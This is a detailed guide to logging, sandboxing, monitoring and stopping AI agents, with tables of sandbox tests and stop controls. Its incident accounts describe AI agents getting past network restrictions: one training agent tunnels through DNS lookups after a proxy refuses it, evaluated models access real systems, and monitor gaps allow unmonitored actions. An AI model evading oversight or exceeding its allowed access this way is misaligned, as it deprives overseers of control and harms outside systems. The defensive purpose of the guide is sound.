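An employer that logs agent activity for one purpose must stick to that purpose. The ICO warns of function creep, where information is gradually used for more than the employer originally intended. In one of its examples, an employer collects data on office network connections to plan desk space and may not reuse it to judge performance without a new lawful basis. Ranking engineers by their number of agent runs would be a similar misuse.

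An impact assessment is required if monitoring is likely to cause high risk, and the ICO recommends one even when it isn't. Workers can normally request the information monitoring has collected about them, so the firm should be able to find one person's records without exposing everyone else's.

### Protecting the log and controlling access

The proxies should be able to add records to the log account but not read, change or delete them, and the agents' accounts should have no rights in it. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included some for its security monitoring tool, so an operator can't assume that an intruder will leave monitoring alone.

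Write-once storage protects logs further. On AWS, a bucket can lock each file until a set date, and in the strictest mode even the account's root user can't delete it sooner. This also prevents the deletion of anything logged by mistake, such as a customer's medical details that slipped through redaction. One solution is to encrypt each run's content with its own key and keep the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key makes that run's content unreadable, although the locked file remains.

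A lock can't prove that the log is complete, because someone who controls the proxy can stop it from writing. Numbering the records makes gaps visible. The proxy can also chain them by computing a hash for each record from the record itself and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is record n and H is the hash function. Changing record 500 changes every hash from 500 onwards, so an auditor who saved a later hash elsewhere will notice. Someone who takes over the proxy can still write false records from then on, but can't change earlier ones undetected.

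On-call engineers need the metadata quickly and should have standing access to it. Reading the content should require a stated reason and a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits on access to the customer conversations the company retains. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

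Agents that read logs need restrictions too, because the logs may contain hostile instructions. After Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026, staff posted the working prompt in the company's chat system. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, so the team added a canary, a distinctive piece of text, to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. An agent that helps analyse the firm's logs should therefore have no outbound access and no useful credentials.

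### How long to keep it

The firm should keep logs for at least as long as an incident is likely to go unnoticed. At OpenAI, agents wrote their first known file to the package mirror on 20 April 2026. The company connected their activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, 91 days after that first file and 55 days after the agents first reached the internet through the mirror. If the company had kept logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the records of both events by then.

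Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring of the system after its release. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

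These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, starts them on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after it, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

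An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants could be. A proxy log alone would probably not satisfy Article 12 for such an agent, because it contains none of the reasoning or results behind a ranking. The six-month minimum also doesn't apply where other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise, so it doesn't justify keeping every prompt for six months. UK data protection law sets no fixed period, and the ICO expects employers to justify the period they choose and to delete on schedule.

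Keeping metadata for six months and content for 30 days is a sensible starting point for the firm. Investigators can preserve the records of a suspicious run until they close the case.

### Who holds the conversations

The model's provider could keep a second copy of the most sensitive records, since its API receives everything the agent reads. Many business customers avoided this with zero data retention, under which the provider checks each request and then discards it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

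Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. When an attacker uses a stolen key, each request looks normal and only the pattern is unusual. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

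Many customers accepted this argument but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, adding another company that stores their data meant notifying their own clients and changing contracts. Some customers also work under rules about who may see legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own cleared staff to review anything suspicious.

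OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system that analyses related interactions while the content stays in the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys. OpenAI says it receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The main exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review and for the reports US law requires. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that the technical details were not yet public, so outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim about what it receives.

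Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, followed in September and reached public beta in November. Customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep the data for 30 days, and that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, occasionally scans it for 15 minutes at a time. If a scan finds a possible problem, the customer gets an alert about the conversations involved. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data.

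The two companies therefore agree that detecting misuse across sessions requires stored conversations, and they disagree mostly about who should hold them. They are right that storage is needed, because software can't compare a request with one that wasn't kept. It is less clear how long to keep conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic never explained why it chose 30 days, and that an attacker might escape detection by spacing out the work. Neither company said in its announcement how much misuse these scans catch that checks on single requests miss. Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention until the new system was ready, so it evidently considered the risk tolerable for them in the meantime.

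Letting the customer hold the stored conversations works well when the customer is the victim, for example of a stolen key or an agent that does more than it was asked to. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the detailed alerts go to the suspect and the provider has to act without reading the evidence. An intruder in the customer's cloud might also delete the conversations, so the firm should keep them in its log account and let the scanning software read only that storage.

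Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage and data transfer. Staff time is likely to cost more, since the customer's own employees now have to deal with the alerts.

### What reviewers' time goes on

Snowflake has published one of the few counts of how such reviews turn out. Its detector reads the sequence of requests, tool calls and results in an agent's session and looks mainly for people misusing agents for cyberattacks. Reviewers examined 610 internal sessions that it had flagged:

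| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Most of the flagged sessions resembled attacks but were legitimate work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The confirmed cases included attempts that other controls had blocked and sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user asked for.

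Assuming each review took 15 minutes, the whole set would take about 152 hours, or just over seven hours for each confirmed case. If all the unresolved sessions were confirmed too, the figure would still be about three hours. Such ratios are normal when misuse is rare. Suppose one of the firm's 1,000 daily runs is harmful, and a detector catches it but also flags 2% of the rest. Reviewers will get about 21 alerts a day, 20 of them false.

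Snowflake warns that its figures don't represent accuracy in production. Its reviewers saw only sessions selected by the detector, so the count can't show how many harmful ones were missed. They also applied a conservative standard. The figures can't be applied to proxy logs either, because those logs contain neither the original request nor evidence that someone had authorised the work, and Snowflake's reviewers could check both. A reviewer with only the proxy log might need longer for each alert or leave more of them unresolved.

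The firm can save reviewers time by recording that context before the run starts. The launcher already has the requester's name and the repository, and it could add any approval for unusual work, such as a security test. Reviewers could then dismiss many false alarms without opening the transcript, which also protects the engineer's privacy. Snowflake requires a written reason for every decision and doesn't let reviewers overwrite earlier ones. The company treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not a finding of misconduct. The ICO expects employers to let workers see and challenge the results of monitoring, so the firm should hear the engineer's explanation before it acts on an alert.

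## Testing the restrictions and stopping a run that breaks them

Reviewers who read stored logs usually learn about a leak after it has happened. The firm can find many gaps earlier by testing its restrictions before each run. For the gaps it misses, it needs an alarm and a reliable way to stop the run.

### Tests before each run

The launcher should start the sandbox and run a short test script in it before it starts the agent or copies in any private files. The script should use the same user account and tools that the agent will have. If the agent may start containers, the script should repeat the tests from a container, because the firewall may treat that traffic differently. For the coding agent, the tests might be:

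| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model's API for a short answer | Succeeds |
| Fetch the firm's repository and push to this run's branch | Succeeds |
| Install a known package from the snapshot | Succeeds, and the checksum matches |
| Contact an outside test server without the proxy, over IPv4, IPv6, TCP and UDP | Fails |
| Look up an outside name | Fails |
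| Contact the metadata address, the host and another sandbox | Fails |
| Ask the proxy for an unlisted site | The proxy refuses |
| Push to a repository outside the task | The proxy refuses |
| Call the model's API with another account's key | The proxy refuses |
| Upload a file to the package server | The proxy refuses |

The attempts that must fail are harder to interpret than the ones that must succeed. A connection can fail because the test server is down or the script contains a typo, so the launcher should run the same script on an unrestricted machine, where the outside connections must work. A request can also get out without an answer coming back, particularly over UDP. The firm should therefore run the test server and the test domain's name server itself, and search their logs for the run's number.

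The launcher should also check that the right control refused each request. If the sandbox can't load an unlisted site but the proxy has no record of refusing it, something else broke the connection and the proxy's rule has not been tested.

Testing that permitted actions still succeed also matters for security, because engineers switch off restrictions that break their work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident on 3 June in which a change to the default configuration stopped agents from starting whenever the sandbox was on. The sandbox's proxy didn't support WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. Projects with customised agents still worked, so testing only those projects would have missed the fault.

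Even for a firm with thousands of runs, it makes more sense to test every sandbox than a sample, because the script should take only seconds. If a fault leaves 1% of sandboxes open, testing 100 at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding it. Raising that to 95% takes 299 tests, and the firm still wouldn't know which of the untested sandboxes are open.

### Refusing to start

A test of the restrictions is of little use if the run starts even when the test fails. GitLab's platform runs agents as jobs on machines called runners, and it wraps each job in Anthropic's open-source sandbox. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox software is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs, the job by default runs without it. The job's log contains a warning, but the agent can contact any destination the runner can. The administrator's network rules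 don't apply to that job, so a strict allowlist in the settings is little evidence that the agent was restricted.

GitLab does this so that work can continue. That is defensible for ordinary build jobs, but an agent may finish its work before anyone reads the warning. GitLab has added an option to require the sandbox, so that a job fails without it. An administrator has to switch this option on, and individual projects can't switch it off.

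Even with this option, the job only checks that a command with the sandbox's name is available. A project that supplies its own system image or setup script can give that name to any program, so GitLab warns that the option can't guarantee isolation for these projects. GitLab suggests limiting their jobs with a firewall on the runner or a Kubernetes network policy. The test script instead checks whether a forbidden connection succeeds, which would reveal a missing or fake sandbox.

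The launcher should start the agent only after it has received every expected result. It should count a missing result, a crashed script or a timeout as a failure. For ordinary work, a named person can grant an exception for a single run, but work in the strict class should have no exceptions.

### The open evaluation environment of July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of unauthorised access by Claude models during cybersecurity tests run by another organisation. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. A mistake in the other organisation's configuration gave the models internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. One attempt to contact an outside server before the evaluation would have revealed the mistake.

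The prompts made matters worse by telling the models that their environment was simulated and that they had no internet access. When the models found evidence that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it to fit what the prompt had told them. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic calls its analysis preliminary and doesn't yet know how far the models realised they were attacking real systems.

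Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, evaluations run by default in a sandbox with no internet access, and evaluators must verify the configuration before each one. They should also confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle.

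Every prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. This is a good rule because the instruction still applies if the network control fails, whereas the claim becomes false. But the AISI incidents showed that instructions can only supplement network controls.

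The last practice is live monitoring. A monitor that has been given the permitted scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier finds either, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

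When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic plans to work with the evaluator to find out whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. An evaluator's permission to use the internet therefore depends partly on how well it can stop such a run.

### Checks while the run continues

A sandbox can pass every test and no longer be secure half an hour later if an engineer adds an exception to the allowlist or an update replaces the firewall's rules. In GitLab's system, one file in the project controls how agent jobs run, including their setup commands, and a change to it also affects other people's jobs.

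When the run starts, the launcher can save a checksum of its settings, including the firewall rules, routes, name-lookup settings, allowlist version and the permissions of the agent's identity. Every minute, a program outside the sandbox computes the checksum again and compares it with the saved one. If they differ and nobody has approved the change, the program suspends the run. Approved changes should trigger a new set of tests.

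Checksums don't detect flaws that were there from the start, or changes in a service that the firm doesn't control. So the script inside the sandbox should also repeat a few of the forbidden attempts, perhaps every five minutes. An agent with root could stop the script or fake its results, so the host should also send test traffic through the sandbox's network and treat a missing report as an alarm.

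If the tests run every five minutes, a newly opened route can go unnoticed for up to five minutes, or two and a half on average. More frequent tests would shorten this delay but add traffic that reviewers have to filter out of the logs.

### Letting a model look for gaps

A test script covers only the routes its writer thought of, so Anthropic asks evaluation partners to have the tested model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the exercise closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain the model if it escaped the first.

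The firm should repeat this test after any change to the sandbox's template, the proxy or a service the agent can contact, and before it moves to a more capable model. The model that searches for gaps should be at least as capable as the one that will run in the sandbox. The searching model should have no real credentials, because an escape would put them at risk.

Anthropic suggests testing at length, since some evaluations involve thousands of runs. Suppose that a model makes 300 independent attempts to escape and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, because

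0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a sandbox with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At 1%, an evaluation of 10,000 runs would produce about 100 escapes. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, because a model tends to try the same ideas again, so 300 attempts are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Varying the instructions and using several models helps.

### The alert that did not stop a run

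OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 shows what can happen after a monitor has worked. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays the company's report that an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent tried other search engines without success. It also tried to reach a public chatbot directly, but the web proxy refused the request. The agent then got its questions to a chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on name lookups.

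OpenAI's safety case, its argument for why the training was safe enough to run, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held well enough for an alert to reach a human reviewer, who acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

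The direct harm seems to have been small. Most of the agent's questions contained clues from its task, although in a few it asked for other ways to reach the web. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but took it seriously because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face intrusion. The agent behaved this way even though the training reward already penalised it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

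A test that tried only web requests would have passed in this environment, because the proxy correctly refused them. The lookup test in the table above is meant to catch this kind of gap. An alarm on repeated refusals might also have gone off before the agent got out, since several of its earlier requests had failed.

OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also limited DNS lookups to a short list of domains and record types, and began deploying more detection. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

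OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its own agents attack the new setup before restarting training on 1 October. OpenAI had paused training for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

After July, OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as finding vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave its agents limited internet access. Firms should therefore also test the services that collect logs and issue tokens, which are easy to overlook because they support security.

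OpenAI also says that its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. An easy route that triggers an alarm is acceptable only if the run is then stopped quickly. The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its shutdown systems as well as its monitoring before training resumed.

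OpenAI has since reserved computing power for continuous testing of this kind. According to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents in the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

The monitors need testing too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. An operator can look for unmonitored actions by comparing the number of actions a run took with the number its monitor examined.

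### What a stop has to cut

An agent's activity depends on several things at once, and cutting only one of them can leave part of it going:

| What the stop cuts | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | New decisions by the agent | Programs the agent has already started |
| The sandbox's network | Traffic in and out | Code in the sandbox, and anything the agent started elsewhere |
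| The sandbox's processes | All code in the sandbox | Stolen credentials, and machines or jobs the agent created elsewhere |
| The run's credentials | New use of the firm's services | Code in the sandbox, and signed tokens until they expire |

A stop control should cut all four with one command. If it has to act in sequence, it should cut the network first, because that immediately limits harm to other systems and leaves the evidence in place. The host must also close connections that are already open. It should then freeze the virtual machine instead of deleting it, so that investigators can examine its memory. The token service revokes the run's credentials, and the launcher blocks any machines or further runs that the agent has started.

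If an alert concerns a shared service or a faulty template, every run that uses it may have the same gap, so stopping one run may not be enough. The control therefore needs separate settings for stopping a single run, all runs that share a template or service, and a whole cloud account. At OpenAI in July, about 1,200 agents shared a message board, and stopping only the one that triggered the alarm would have achieved little.

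The stop mechanism must work even if an agent has taken over the sandbox's host or a supporting service. It should run in a separate account, with credentials that no sandbox can obtain, and reach the hosts over a management connection that the agents' network rules don't affect. For the worst case, on-call staff also need a way to shut down the machines through the cloud provider.

### Who may stop a run, and what happens if nobody answers

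The on-call engineer, the run's owner and the monitor should each be able to stop a run without approval. A mistaken stop delays the work and wastes some computing time, but hesitation can let an intrusion spread, so stopping should be easier than restarting. Restarting should require a written explanation of the alert and approval from a second person who doesn't depend on the run's results.

An engineer who dismisses an alert about an agent should have to name the approval or rule that permitted the action. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing such warnings.

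Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely violation of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is the right default when they are uncertain, but a person still has to act. In September the run continued for far longer than 30 minutes after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

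It is safer to suspend the run as soon as a serious alert arrives and leave it suspended until someone clears it, even if that means waiting overnight. This is practical if the firm limits automatic suspension to events that should never happen, such as an outside connection that bypasses the proxy or the use of another run's token. A single refused request shouldn't trigger a suspension, because coding tools cause those all the time.

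The detector in the earlier example raises about 20 false alerts a day across 1,000 runs. If each one suspended a run and took 15 minutes to clear, the firm would lose five hours of running time a day, or 0.5% of the total if an average run lasts an hour.

An automatic stop can itself fail, as OpenAI's did. One remedy is to replace the stop command with a permission that expires, which engineers call a lease. Each run gets a one-minute lease, which the monitor renews as long as the run has no serious alert open. When the lease runs out, the proxy stops forwarding and the host freezes the sandbox. A lost message or a crashed monitor then stops the run instead of letting it continue.

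Both the host and the proxy have to enforce the lease, because traffic that bypasses the proxy, like the lookups in September, would otherwise continue. The lease also means that a monitor outage suspends every run, so the firm needs a spare monitor for work that can't wait.

To avoid a repeat of the September confusion, the on-call engineer should also have a simple display showing whether the run is still active, whether an automatic stop was due and whether it worked. If a stop was due and failed, she should stop the run by hand immediately and find out afterwards why it failed.

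### Rehearsing the stop

The firm can rehearse stopping a run by having a harmless program in an ordinary sandbox break a rule on purpose, for example by using a route to the firm's own test server that the operator has opened for the drill. The team records when the alert sounds, when someone acknowledges it, when the last packet arrives at the test server, and when the code host first rejects the run's token. It should take these times from the servers' logs, because a control panel may show a run as stopped while its programs are still running.

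Some drills should happen at night or without warning. In others, the first person on call should deliberately not answer, or the organiser should disable the automatic stop so that staff have to notice it is missing. A monthly drill is reasonable for the strict class, with another after any change to the monitor or the launcher. The team should also practise stopping a whole group of runs, because permissions and capacity are most likely to cause trouble then.

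Past incidents make good tests for the alarms. OpenAI checked a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Such a replay shows whether an old failure would still get past the alarms, but not how well they detect new kinds of failure. A firm can add each of its own incidents and near misses to the set.

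### How long an agent stays loose

The time for which an agent can use a gap is the sum of the delays:

exposure = detection + wait for an answer + decision and stop

Suppose that a monitor raises an alert 15 minutes after a run first gets out, that a person acknowledges it three minutes later, and that the operator has limited the sandbox to 10 KB per second. The decision and stop in the first row take as long as OpenAI's did in September:

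| Arrangement | Detection | Wait for an answer | Decision and stop | Total | Most data that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People stop the run after two and a half hours | 15 min | 3 min | 150 min | 168 min | 101 MB |
| The run stops unless someone clears the alert within 30 minutes | 15 min | Up to 30 min | 1 min | 46 min | 28 MB |
| The alert suspends the run at once | 15 min | None | 1 min | 16 min | 10 MB |

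Doubling the monitor's speed would reduce the exposure by only 4% in the first row, but by 47% in the last. A firm that is slow to stop runs should therefore fix that before it buys faster detection. If 40 runs share the same gap, the first arrangement gives agents up to 40 × 168 minutes, or 112 hours of running time, to use it.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. The teams then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm, so about an hour could pass even if everything went to plan.

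The amount of data is a poor measure of harm in some cases, because a password fits into a single request and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Even the third arrangement is too slow to stop such actions. Only a control that blocks them beforehand will help, such as a credential with narrow permissions, a proxy rule or a classifier that checks each tool call. Stopping a run quickly is more useful against harm that builds up over time, such as when an agent copies a large archive or moves from one system to the next.

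### What continuous monitoring costs

OpenAI's expanded monitoring begins with detectors that read the model's internal activity as it generates each token (a small unit of text). The detectors pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for any model at least as capable as its Sol model, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. Since concluding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools.

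OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate their output, with large differences between workloads. At that rate, a firm that spent $50,000 a month on running models would spend another $10,000 on monitoring them. The estimate is for OpenAI's own system. Customers who use a model through an API normally can't read its internal activity, so they would have to pay for a second model to read transcripts instead. That could cost more or less, depending on the second model and how much it reads.

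For the coding agent, the firm can start by applying simple rules to the proxy and firewall logs. These rules need hardly any computing power and can detect a direct connection attempt, a burst of refusals, a gap in the record numbers or a credential that appears in the wrong place. A model that reads every action is worth paying for in the cybersecurity evaluation, where the agent has no safeguards of its own. For the research agent, which falls between the two, a cheap model could check only the pages and requests that the rules have flagged.
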